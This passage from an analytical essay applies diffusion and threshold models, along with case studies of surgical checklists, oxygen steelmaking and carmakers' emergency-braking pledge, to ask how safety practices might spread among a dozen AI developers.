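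Later evidence is also mixed. A review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, reached the conclusion in its title. The best evidence that implementation matters comes from South Carolina, where a sustained statewide effort reduced deaths by 22%, according to *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*. But hospitals willing to keep up such an effort may have been improving anyway. If the figure is about right, careful implementation helps a good deal, though the effect is still well below what the pilot suggested.

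Poor use of the checklist in Ontario and an inflated estimate from the pilot probably both contributed to the difference in results. Researchers can't tell from outcome data how much each mattered, because the death rate would stay the same whether teams ignored the checklist or used it without benefit. They would have to watch a representative sample of operations to find out.

### One decision and hundreds of operations

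A little over two years passed between the first Ontario hospital adopting the surgical checklist and the last. Adoption required only about a hundred decisions, many of them hurried by a public deadline. Using the checklist depends on far more people. The median hospital performed 633 operations in the three months studied after adoption, and in each one a surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses had to stop and talk to one another at three points. A surgeon who thinks the checklist is a waste of time can rush through it, and a junior nurse may not object.

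Inside the hospital, the practice still has to spread from person to person, much as a new drug does among doctors. This may be why local leaders and training seem to matter. Adapting the checklist may also help. *International Perspectives* argues that staff are more willing to use a checklist that has been changed to suit their team, although in Ontario the type of checklist made no clear difference to outcomes.

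A regulator can count the hospitals that have a checklist much more easily than it can tell whether a team has had a real conversation. Haynes and colleagues had a full-time data collector at every hospital they studied and still could not measure how often teams did the introductions and briefings the checklist requires.

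## The same adoption process with a million adopters and with twelve

Ontario's hospitals took a little over two years to make about a hundred decisions. A dozen AI companies have far fewer to make, so a practice seems likely to spread faster among them than among a million doctors. Real cases can't show whether the number of adopters alone makes the difference, because companies and doctors differ in so many other ways. A mathematical model can vary the number of adopters while keeping everything else the same.

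### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing researcher, published the standard model in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven long-lasting consumer products. He assumed that the time at which someone first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. If F is the share of the population that has adopted, each remaining non-adopter adopts at the rate

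p + qF

The constant p represents outside influence, such as advertising, which is the same however many people have adopted. The constant q represents imitation. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) notes that imitation in this sense can include much more than conversation. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, and some people buy a product to signal their status. Anything that makes adoption more likely as the number of adopters grows can count towards q.

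Researchers have fitted the model to many products. By 1990, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann could compare 213 applications in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of marketing course notes summarising such research, gives averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 a year for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. The calculations below mostly use p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. These values are for consumer products, and nobody has estimated them for AI safety methods, so the resulting dates are illustrations rather than forecasts.

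With these values, a non-adopter has about a 3% chance of adopting within a year if nobody else has adopted. The yearly adoption rate rises to 0.22 (about a 20% chance over a year) when half the population has adopted, and approaches 0.41 when nearly everyone has.

In a very large population, chance differences between individuals average out and F follows a smooth S-shaped curve. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the formula:

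F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Rearranging it gives the time needed to reach any share F:

t = ln[(1 + qF/p) / (1 − F)] / (p + q)

For 90% adoption, the expression in square brackets is 12.4 divided by 0.1, or 124. Its natural logarithm is 4.82, and dividing that by 0.41 gives 11.8 years.

As with tetracycline, a good fit to the curve doesn't prove that people imitated one another. Peres and colleagues describe a rival explanation for consumer products, in which a steadily falling price brings in buyers with lower and lower incomes. According to the course notes, simple versions of the Bass model also tend to overestimate q and underestimate p.

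### Twelve adopters

A smooth curve makes no sense for twelve companies, because the number of adopters can only jump from one whole number to the next. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model, proposed by Niu in 2002, that treats each adoption as a chance event. Suppose that k of the twelve companies have adopted. Each of the other 12 − k adopts at the rate p + qk/11, where the divisor is eleven because a company doesn't imitate itself. The next adoption, by whichever company it happens to be, therefore comes at the rate

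(12 − k)(p + qk/11)

The average wait for the next adoption is one divided by this rate. Before anyone has adopted, the rate is 12 × 0.03 = 0.36 a year, so the first adoption takes 2.8 years on average. The second takes another 1.4 years. The waits shorten to about eight months in the middle, then lengthen as fewer companies are left to adopt. The waits from k = 0 to k = 10 add up to an average of 12.0 years for eleven of the twelve to adopt.

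The table compares the average times for twelve adopters and for a million, with the same p and q.

| | Twelve adopters | A million adopters |
|---|---|---|
| First adoption | 2.8 years | 18 minutes |
| Half have adopted | 7.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Eleven-twelfths have adopted | 12.0 years | 12.2 years |
| All have adopted | 14.5 years | 41 years |

The small group is no faster than the large one until most members have adopted. *Monotone convergence of spreading processes on networks* (Fibich, Golan and Schochet, 2024) proves more generally that if everyone can influence everyone else, and the greatest possible influence on each member doesn't depend on group size, the expected share of adopters at any given date is higher in larger groups. Intuitively, adoption by imitation is fastest when about half the group has adopted, because there are many adopters to imitate and many others left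 to imitate them. At any given date, some small groups will by chance have barely started and others will have nearly finished, and imitation is slow in both.

The small group finishes much sooner. Near the end of the process, each holdout adopts at a rate of about 0.41 a year, which halves the number of holdouts every 1.7 years. A population of a million that has reached 90% adoption still has 100,000 holdouts, and getting down to one takes nearly 17 halvings, or almost three decades. The twelve companies have one holdout left after the eleventh adoption, and it adopts 2.4 years later on average.

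In the model, 99% of a million doctors have adopted within 18 years, and the last doctor to adopt hardly matters for patients overall. The last of twelve AI companies is 8% of all adopters and may have one of the most capable models, so it is valuable that the last adopter comes sooner in a group of twelve.

The outcome is also much less predictable in the small group. Eleven of the twelve companies take an average of twelve years to adopt, with a standard deviation of 4.1 years, so eight or sixteen years would be unremarkable. For 90% of a million adopters, the standard deviation is about five days. Almost half of the variance in the small group comes from the wait for the first adoption. After five years, a third of a large population has adopted, while a group of twelve still has a 17% chance of having no adopters. Observers might easily conclude that the companies had rejected the practice,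 even though they were no more reluctant than anyone else.

The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly a practice spreads among a million doctors, because it assumes that every doctor responds to all the others. Most doctors know only a few colleagues' habits. *A Generalized Bass Model for Product Growth in Networks* (2016) analyses populications in which each person has a limited number of contacts and finds that adoption is slower than the Bass model projects. A dozen rival companies can all watch one another, so they may have an advantage, but it comes from being well connected, and companies that kept their methods secret would not have it. Values of q that researchers estimated from actual sales may already reflect some of the delay.

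### Higher rates and a first adopter

Faster adoption among twelve companies has to come from higher values of p or q. The next table shows the effect of changing them.

| | p | q | 90% of a large population | Eleven of twelve companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.03 | 0.38 | 11.8 years | 12.0 years |
| Three times the imitation | 0.03 | 1.14 | 5.0 years | 6.4 years |
| Ten times the outside influence | 0.30 | 0.38 | 4.5 years | 4.1 years |
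| Very weak outside influence | 0.001 | 0.51 | 16.5 years | 92 years |

A tenfold increase in outside influence would speed up adoption in either group by a similar amount, but it is far more practical with twelve companies because one advocate could visit them all repeatedly. The increase also makes the timing more predictable, cutting the standard deviation for eleven companies from 4.1 years to 1.3.

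The last row uses the course notes' averages for developed countries. With such a low p, a small group adopts far more slowly than a large one. A population of a million gets about a thousand adopters in the first year without any imitation, and others can then copy them. Twelve companies would wait 83 years on average for the first adoption. The remaining ten would then take about nine years.

That case is less worrying if one of the twelve companies invented the method, since that company would probably already be using it. With one adopter at the start, the average time to reach eleven is 9.3 years with the original values and 8.8 years with very weak outside influence. A method from a university or a small nonprofit would start with no adopters among the twelve, so getting one company to try it could matter more than anything its inventors do later.

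### Granovetter's thresholds

In the Bass model, everyone eventually adopts if p is above zero. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter described a process that can stop permanently before everyone has joined. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks for that person. His main example was a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also applied the idea to strikes, voting and the spread of innovations.

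If twelve companies have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 11, the company with a threshold of 0 adopts a safety method without waiting for anyone. That gives the company with a threshold of 1 the one example it needs. Two adopters are enough for the third company, and so on until all twelve have adopted.

If the second company's threshold is raised from 1 to 2, the first company adopts as before, but every other company needs to see at least two adopters and there is only one, so the process stops. The average threshold has risen only from 5.5 to about 5.6.

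Granovetter used the same example with a crowd of 100 to argue that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A journalist who saw one company adopt the method and eleven do nothing would probably report that the industry opposed it. If all twelve had adopted it, the journalist might have praised an industry consensus, even though the two groups of companies are practically identical.

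The evenly spaced thresholds are artificial. Suppose instead that each company's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 11, independently of the others. There is a 35% chance that no company has a threshold of 0, in which case none adopts. There is a further 13% chance that exactly one company adopts. All twelve adopt in only 20% of cases, and in the remaining 31% or so, adoption stops somewhere in between.

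Real decision-makers are less rigid than this. A company might adopt slightly before its threshold because a manager is enthusiastic, or hold back after passing it because the relevant team is busy. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a little of this randomness to Granovetter's model and simulated groups of different sizes. They drew thresholds from a bell curve averaging 25% of the group and allowed members who had joined to drop out.

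In groups of 1,000, the randomness removed nearly all of the uncertainty. The occasional person who acted early was enough to bridge any gap in the thresholds, and everyone joined within ten rounds. In groups of ten, the results still varied widely after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points in the share taking part. Small groups tend to have wider gaps and fewer people who might happen to bridge them. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that the organiser of a small group needs to make sure the people willing to go first are there, while the organiser of a large one can concentrate on general enthusiasm.

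In Granovetter's model, a person may also give friends more weight than strangers, and a company might similarly pay most attention to its closest rival. Suppose the company that blocked the process above needs two of the twelve, or 17%, to have adopted. If it gives the first adopter three times the weight of any other company, that one adoption counts as three out of fourteen, or 21%, so the company adopts and the others follow.

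Extra weight can also hinder adoption, because a close rival that has not adopted counts for more too. When Granovetter's colleagues simulated friendships in the evenly spaced crowd of 100, the most common result in most versions was a single rioter. In the crowd with the gap, friendships rarely raised the number of rioters above five or ten.

### Whether opinion leaders still matter

Opinion leaders may start chains of influence among doctors, and such chains may still matter among twelve companies, even if an advocate can visit them all.

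The Bass model gives this idea some support. Without any imitation among companies, direct persuasion at a rate (p) of about 0.17 a year would lead eleven of the twelve to adopt in the same 12.0 years. At that rate, each company that has not yet adopted has a 16% chance of doing so within a year, which seems achievable for a good method with a persistent advocate. But imitation still helps when direct persuasion is strong. With p at 0.30, eleven companies adopt in 4.1 years on average with the usual amount of imitation and in 7.0 years without it.

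The threshold model makes the chain look more important. In the stalled example, with one adopter and eleven companies waiting, an advocate needs to persuade only one more company. Any of the eleven will do, because a second adopter is enough for the two companies with a threshold of 2, and the rest then follow. The other ten companies adopt even if the advocate never visited them.

A refusal can have just as large an effect. If the thresholds are evenly spaced and the company with a threshold of 5 never adopts, the five companies below it adopt, but the next one needs six examples and the process stops. If the company that refuses is equally likely to be any of the twelve, the average number of adopters falls from twelve to five and a half. In the Bass model, the same refusal would reduce the number of adopters by little more than one. In a large profession, one refusal would probably have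 no noticeable effect, because many other people would have similar thresholds and some would adopt early anyway.

After such a refusal, persuading the most reluctant company would work much better than the obvious choice, persuading the next most willing one, which has a threshold of 6. Persuading that company would give six adopters, but the next company needs seven, so adoption would stop. Persuading the most reluctant company would also give six adopters, but the company with a threshold of 6 would then follow, and eventually all except the one that refused would adopt. An advocate can seldom know companies' thresholds this precisely, and the most reluctant company is presumably the hardest to persuade. Still, persuading an unlikely adopter early may be worth more than it seems.

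Opinion leaders also remain useful inside each company. After management decides to adopt a practice, hundreds or thousands of staff must still change how they work, and the large-population results apply to them, including the long tail of late adopters. If 1,000 employees took up a practice at the original consumer rates, the last would do so after about 25 years. Managers can require it much sooner, but staff may then comply only on paper, as some surgical teams in Ontario did. A respected engineer who uses a new test to find real problems may persuade colleagues in a way that an instruction cannot.

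Opinion leaders can therefore still matter among a dozen companies. The companies don't need one to hear about a practice, but their decisions can depend on which company adopts it first and which refuses, perhaps more than decisions in a large profession do.

### Strategy and other omissions

Both models assume that one company's adoption can only make the others more willing to adopt. Among rivals it may have the opposite effect, for instance if a company prefers to let a competitor pay to find out whether a method works. In the Bass model, q would then be negative for some companies, and in Granovetter's model a company might have an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

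The companies in these models also react only to what others have already done, whereas real companies try to predict what their rivals will do and how those rivals will respond to them. In the earlier example, two companies each need two others to adopt, and only one has. Granovetter's model doesn't include promises between companies, so adoption stops there. If the two companies could talk, they would see that adopting together would meet both their conditions, and adoption would resume if each believed the other's promise to adopt.

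Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, deals with these calculations. Granovetter preferred thresholds because game theory typically assumed that everyone decides at the same moment, and because it became hard to use as the number of different participants grew. These reasons are persuasive for a crowd of 100 strangers but weaker for twelve companies, and weaker still if only three or four of them have frontier models.

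Extensions of the Bass model only partly fit a small group of competing adopters. Langrené and colleagues describe one by Altinkemer and Shen that includes competition between two firms such as Sony and Microsoft, but those firms are sellers, and the adopters are their many customers. Another, by Guarnera and Sebastiani, allows adopters to give up a practice later. That could matter a good deal for a safety method that slows a company's work, since each company that dropped it would also leave the others with one fewer example to follow.

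## Steel makers and the basic oxygen furnace

Few companies made steel in the United States in the 1950s, and each could easily find out what the others were building. In 1952 an Austrian company began making steel by a cheaper method, the basic oxygen process. A small Michigan company adopted it two years later, but the two largest American producers, U.S. Steel and Bethlehem, had no such furnaces until about 1964. Economists have disagreed about whether the large companies were badly run or sensibly kept using furnaces they already owned. Game theory suggests another possibility, that rivals may adopt a method at different times even when they are identical and equally well managed.

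### From Linz to Michigan

Steelmakers first turn iron ore into pig iron, then remove carbon, phosphorus and other impurities. Most American companies did the second step in open hearth furnaces, which burned oil above a bath of molten iron and took eight to ten hours per batch. These furnaces made about 89% of American steel in 1953, according to *Henry J. Kaiser Company v. McLouth Steel Corp* (1966), a patent decision by a federal court in Michigan. A basic oxygen furnace instead blows pure oxygen onto the iron from above. The oxygen burns off the impurities, which produces enough heat that the furnace needs no other fuel.

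Several European inventors had tried blowing oxygen into molten iron from above, but none had made it work commercially. In June 1949, engineers at VOEST, a steel company in Linz, Austria, found that a gentler jet removed the phosphorus without damaging the furnace lining. VOEST was rebuilding after the war and wanted to avoid the high cost of new open-hearth furnaces. It began commercial production with the method in November 1952.

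McLouth Steel of Michigan was developing a new plant and sent representatives to Austria. In November 1954 it signed a contract with Kaiser, which held the American licence, for technical help, according to Judge Adams's 1975 opinion in *Kaiser Industries Corp. v. Jones & Laughlin Steel Corp*. A trade report of the time, *Second and Third Oxygen Converter Plants in U. S. Under Construction*, reported that a plant at Jones & Laughlin was expected to open in early 1957 and one at Kaiser Steel in 1958. When Jones & Laughlin, a major producer, started its furnace, Time magazine reported that the furnace made 54 tons of steel in 37 minutes. That is almost 90 tons an hour, compared with about 30 for an open hearth that makes 275 tons in nine hours.

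Bethlehem nevertheless opened a $200 million open hearth shop in Maryland in 1958, according to a history of the industry from ASM International, a society for materials engineers. Oxygen furnaces overtook open hearths in the United States only around 1970.

Kaiser and its Austrian partners sued McLouth, the first adopter, in 1957 for using the process without a licence. The trial took 150 days, and in 1966 the Michigan court ruled the main patent invalid because its claims did not properly describe the invention. The patent's owners had also sued Jones & Laughlin, and in 1975 the appeal court held that Jones & Laughlin could rely on McLouth's victory. An early adopter may therefore have to pay for a legal defence that also benefits its rivals.

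### Whether the large companies were slow

In *Big Steel, Invention, and Innovation* (1966), Walter Adams and Joel Dirlam tested an idea associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, that large firms with market power are the best innovators. They argued that the large American steel companies had been slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace. A small Austrian company had developed the process and a small American one had introduced it to the United States, while the largest American companies kept investing in open hearths.

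The best defence of those companies depends on whether they were replacing furnaces or building new ones. A company can't recover the money it spent on an open hearth by closing it, so a replacement makes sense only if it saves enough in running costs to pay for itself. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, cites estimates by Vaughan and Russell that an oxygen furnace saved at most $1.10 a ton and cost $18 per ton of capacity to build, in 1968 dollars. If the furnace lasts 20 years, that is a return of only about 2%. When scrap was cheap compared with molten iron, the oxygen furnace cost more to run than the open hearth.

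A company that needs new capacity has to pay for a furnace either way, so it compares the cost of building each kind as well as the cost of running it. In an article on the Austrian process, Time reported that an oxygen furnace cost half as much to build as an open hearth and made steel for about $3 a ton less. The size of the saving is uncertain, but a furnace that costs half as much to build can be the better choice even if it is no cheaper to run.

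Tarr therefore concludes that companies were right to keep modern open hearths but should not have built new ones after 1956. The basic oxygen process was not fully proven by then, but it had been running commercially for four years. By this standard Bethlehem's 1958 shop was a mistake, although the company must have decided to build it some time before it opened. Adams and Dirlam seem to have been right about new furnaces in the late 1950s, while their critics seem to have been right about existing ones.

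To measure how well each country's managers had chosen, Tarr also divided the growth in oxygen steel output by the growth in total steel output. From 1956 to 1964 the United States scored 132%, the highest of the countries he compared, and Japan scored 61%. This is weak evidence that American managers chose better, because slow-growing industries tend to score higher on this measure. If one country's total output rises by 10 million tons and its oxygen output rises by 13 million, because some open hearths close, it scores 130%. Another country that adds 30 million tons, 18 million of them from oxygen furnaces, scores only 60% despite having built more oxygen capacity. A company that replaces an old open hearth with a new one barely affects the score.

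National figures also can't show whether large companies were slower than small ones. Oster (1982), in *The Diffusion of Innovation among Steel Firms*, compared individual plants, because one company's plants often differed widely. Using data from several large firms, she estimated how productive the new furnaces were and then looked at why some firms adopted them faster. This was partly because the furnace would be more profitable at some plants than at others, which supports the defence. But firm size also mattered. Together with how late U.S. Steel and Bethlehem adopted the furnace, this suggests that the condition of their plants does not fully explain why the largest companies took so long. It doesn't prove that they were badly managed, since early oxygen furnaces were small and may have suited small companies better.

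The Soviet Union had in effect a single adopter, but this did not make adoption fast. Tarr describes how Soviet engineers produced steel commercially with a version of the process in 1956, yet the national plan for 1959 to 1965 still assigned 79% of new steelmaking capacity to open hearths. A United Nations steel committee had advised against building any more open hearths. Its Soviet representative criticised the plan in a trade journal, and the argument eventually reached Khrushchev. The planners could have changed the whole industry with one decision, so their mistake affected all of it too.

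### Three Canadian companies

Canada's three large steelmakers together produced around 80% of its steel. Buzacott (1980), in *Scale and Process Innovation*, examined each of their furnace decisions between 1950 and 1978.

| | Output in 1956 | First oxygen furnaces in use |
|---|---|---|
| Dofasco | 0.6 million tons | 1954 |
| Algoma | 1.1 million tons | a few years after approval in 1956 |
| Stelco | 2.4 million tons | 1971 |

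Stelco's main works were about a mile from Dofasco's, and Canadian steel companies kept few secrets from one another, so Stelco must have known about the new furnaces from the start. Yet it added another open hearth in 1961 and began using the new furnaces 17 years after Dofasco did.

Buzacott asked whether each company had simply chosen the cheapest way to meet the demand it expected. The size of the early furnaces mattered. In the mid-1950s, the largest oxygen plant a company could build made about half a million tons of steel a year. Dofasco's open hearths were already fully used, and adding more would have required a whole new shop. An oxygen plant of that size met its needs almost exactly. Stelco had added a million tons of open hearth capacity in 1952 and had spare capacity. A few years later, it found that feeding oxygen into its open hearths could increase their output by about 40%.

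By the mid-1960s companies could build much larger oxygen furnaces and, judging by the model, Stelco should have switched. But it was short of molten iron to feed them until a new blast furnace opened in 1968. Buzacott notes that the three companies adopted other innovations, such as continuous casting, at similar times, so Stelco was probably not averse to new technology in general.

The explanation is plausible, but one could easily find a similar one for almost any sequence of three dates. To make the model fit, Buzacott had to assume that Dofasco accepted a lower return on major investments, and that cheap fuel and scrap may have made Stelco's last open hearth worthwhile. He also assumed that the timing of a company's investments had no effect on its sales. This excludes any strategy towards rivals, so his results can show only that such strategy isn't needed to explain the dates.

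The Canadian case does show that a small group of well-informed companies can still take a long time to adopt a good practice. A steel company considers a new plant perhaps once a decade, and until then its existing furnaces give it a reason to wait. Frontier developers train new models much more often, so they have frequent chances to adopt a new method. Their existing systems give them less reason to wait, though they might also delay a method that requires them to rebuild their training software.

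### Why rivals copy one another

Companies may copy a rival even when their own circumstances give them little reason to. In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sorted the many theories of imitation into two groups. In the first, a company copies another that it thinks has better information. In the second, it copies to keep level with a competitor or to limit the rivalry between them.

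If a large AI developer starts using a new test for dangerous behaviour, a smaller developer might copy it, reasoning that the larger one has more researchers and has probably found the test useful. Copying saves the smaller developer some work, but it can mislead an entire industry. If a third company copies the second, which only copied the first, the three adoptions are no more evidence that the test is useful than one would be. The reasoning is also weaker when the company that goes first is small and the others are large. McLouth's success showed that an oxygen furnace could work, but not whether it was the best choice for a company the size of U.S. Steel.

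Copying a rival to avoid falling behind can make sense even if the rival has no special knowledge. If a competitor makes a risky investment and you make the same one, you will both do well or both do badly, so you won't fall far behind. If you stay out and the investment succeeds, the competitor may use its profits to take your customers. A cautious manager might therefore copy a decision they think is probably wrong.

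Frederick Knickerbocker found a similar pattern in *Oligopolistic Reaction and Multinational Enterprise* (1973), a study of 187 American companies that set up factories abroad between 1948 and 1967. Companies in the same industry tended to enter a country within a few years of one another. This bunching was generally stronger in industries that a few companies dominated, which suggests that rivals were copying one another. It was weaker in the most concentrated industries, perhaps because companies there had learned to avoid provoking one another. Some of the bunching could also have had a common cause, such as a new import tariff, which would give every company a reason to build a local factory at around the same time.

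A company that copies to get information should copy whoever seems to know most, while one that copies to keep level should copy its closest competitors. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* tests these predictions on Japanese soft-drink makers, which often launch similar products at around the same time, and finds support for both. These makers duplicate one another's products much more than American companies do, so the amount of copying seems to depend on the market as well as on the number of firms.

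In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the American economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly twelve innovations spread among large companies in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. On average, it took about eight years from the first adoption for half of the companies to follow, but the range was from less than a year to about fifteen. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and when they required a smaller investment relative to the companies' size.

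In Mansfield's model, as in the Bass model, adoption becomes more likely as the number of adopters rises, so the model doesn't show whether companies were learning from rivals or trying to keep up with them. His findings still give some idea of what to expect for AI safety. Many safety methods are cheap compared with the cost of training a frontier model, which should help them spread, but it is much less clear whether they are profitable.

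### Why rivals wait or race to be first

A rival's adoption can also make a company less eager to adopt. A steelmaker that cuts its costs before its competitors do can make a large profit at the old price, or lower its price and take their customers. Once most steelmakers have cut their costs, the price of steel has probably fallen, and the next company to adopt gains less.

In *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) proved that this is enough to spread adoption out over time. The companies in the model are identical and know exactly what the innovation is worth. If all of them planned to adopt on the same day, at least one would do better by changing its date. It could adopt earlier and have a larger advantage for a while, or adopt later and pay less, because the cost of adopting falls with time. They therefore adopt on different dates. The result holds even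 when the number of companies grows without limit.

In Reinganum's analysis, each company chooses its adoption date in advance and keeps to it. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole considered what happens if companies can respond to one another. If going first is more profitable than going second, a company that knows its rival's planned date can adopt just before then, and the rival can respond by moving earlier still. With two companies, this can continue until adopting early costs the first company so much that it ends up no better off than the second. If going first brings only a small advantage, both companies may wait and adopt together.

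In an example with three identical companies, the timing of adoption depends heavily on whether the gain from adopting falls or rises as others adopt. Adoption costs 12 at the start, and the cost falls by 1 a year. Each company adopts as soon as its immediate gain covers the cost.

In the first case, a single adopter gains 10, two gain 6 each and three gain 3 each. The first company adopts in year 2, when the cost has fallen to 10. The second would gain only 6, so it waits until year 6, and the third waits until year 9. In the second case, a single adopter gains 3, two gain 6 each and three gain 10 each. Nobody adopts until year 9, when the cost has fallen to 3. One company then adopts, which raises the gain for the next to 6 and for the last to 10, so all three adopt at once.

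| Year | Cost | Adopters if gains fall (10, 6, 3) | Adopters if gains rise (3, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adoption finishes in year 9 in both cases. As in Granovetter's model, the number of adopters before then is a poor guide to what the companies want. In year 8, the last company in the first case appears stubborn, although it is identical to the others, and the practice in the second case appears to have failed.

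This rule ignores foresight, which could change the dates a great deal. When gains fall, a company that expects its rivals to follow may wait beyond year 2, because it won't keep a gain of 10 for long. But it may also adopt earlier for fear that a rival will be first. We can't tell from the rule which effect is stronger.

Foresight speeds adoption when each company that adopts raises the gain for the others. Suppose one company looks ahead and the other two follow the simple rule. In year 6 the cost is 6, and a company that adopted alone would gain only 3. But its adoption would raise the gain for a second company to 6, just enough to cover the cost, and the third would then follow. The far-sighted company ends up with a gain of 10 for a cost of 6, and all three adopt three years sooner. If all three look ahead and trust one another to do so, they can adopt together in year 2, when a gain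 of 10 covers the cost for each. Seven of the nine years of waiting are therefore due only to each company's failure to count on the others.

The dates when steel companies adopted the furnace can't show which of these explanations is closest to the truth, because staggered dates arise both in Reinganum's model, where the companies are identical, and in Buzacott's, where they differ and ignore one another. A researcher would need evidence of what managers expected their rivals to do, such as board minutes.

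### Which safety practices reward a single adopter

AI safety practices can resemble either case in the example. Consider a training method that makes a model less likely to delete a customer's files by mistake. A developer that alone has this method could use it to win cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals. Once every developer has it, the method no longer gives customers a reason to choose one over another. The gain falls with each adopter, so the first developer may move quickly and the last may take much longer. People who want every developer to use the method should expect adoption to start without much help and save their effort for the last companies. They could make the method cheaper to copy, although this also reduces the reward for inventing the next one.

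Refusing to help with dangerous biology experiments is probably more like the second case. If only one developer's model refuses, some legitimate scientists whose questions resemble dangerous ones will switch to a competitor. If every leading model refuses, the developer loses fewer of them, though some may turn to open-weight models. Similarly, a company that delays a release to finish safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some companies have responded to this with competitor clauses, which let them relax their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones.

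A practice can also become cheaper or more useful as more companies adopt it. An outside organisation that has built tests for one developer can adapt them for the next at a lower cost. An arrangement for sharing information about attacks on models is useless with one member and becomes more useful as others join. In these cases an agreement to start together could bring adoption forward by years, as in the example, and one company willing to accept an early loss may be enough if the others are nearly ready.

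Other practices may change from one type to the other as they spread. The first developer to publish detailed safety tests might get a lot of praise, and the second little. By the time most have done so, regulators and customers may expect it, and a company that refuses will have to explain why. If the gains in the example were 10, 3 and 6, one company would adopt in year 2 and the other two would wait until year 9. The long gap would arise because the second company had the least to gain, not because the first company's example had failed.

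A company may copy only part of a safety practice. *When mimicry leads to divergence* criticises models of imitation that treat each firm as a single decision-maker with a yes-or-no choice. It argues that a firm's internal structure also influences which parts of a competitor's strategy it copies. For example, a developer with a large security team might copy a rival's protections against theft, while one with a large policy team might copy the rival's published document.

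For some practices, the private gain may be too small no matter how many companies adopt them. A test that lowers the chance of a disaster mainly benefits people who are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that pays for it. If the gains were 1, 1 and 1, all three companies in the example would wait until year 11, and neither a race nor a promise to move together would make them adopt sooner. A law could, by penalizing companies that don't adopt. Customers or insurers could do the same by refusing to deal with companies that skip the test.

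## Twenty carmakers and automatic emergency braking

In March 2016, twenty carmakers that sold nearly every new car in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by September 2022. The promise was not legally binding, but all twenty kept it, five of them only in the final year. The braking systems they promised were much weaker than those a later federal rule requires, and the industry has challenged that rule in court.

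### What the carmakers promised

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect that a car is about to crash. It warns the driver and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't do enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, brokered the pledge jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers that tests and rates cars. Ten carmakers had joined by September 2015 and ten more joined the following March, when IIHS (2016) put the combined share of all twenty at over 99% of the American market.

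The required performance was modest. According to a fact sheet from NHTSA (2016), a system had to reduce the car's speed by at least 10 miles per hour (mph) in one of two track tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that slowed from 25 mph to 15 before hitting the target would pass. That reduction is still useful because the car would hit with 64% less energy, since a moving car's energy depends on the square of its speed. The pledge also required a driver warning, but it did not require the system to detect pedestrians or work at highway speeds.

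In the 2016 announcement, the carmakers promised the feature on "virtually all" cars and trucks weighing up to 8,500 pounds when loaded. This meant at least 95% of such vehicles that each company built for the American market in the year starting 1 September 2022. Companies had until 2024 to include cars with manual gearboxes and until 2025 to include trucks of 8,501 to 10,000 pounds.

### Seven years of progress reports

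Each carmaker reported the share of its new vehicles that had a qualifying system. The table gives these percentages for production years ending on 31 August, with companies that reached 95% earliest at the top. "95+" means only that the company was still above the target.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
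| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
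| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Stellantis (formerly Fiat Chrysler) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
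| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |

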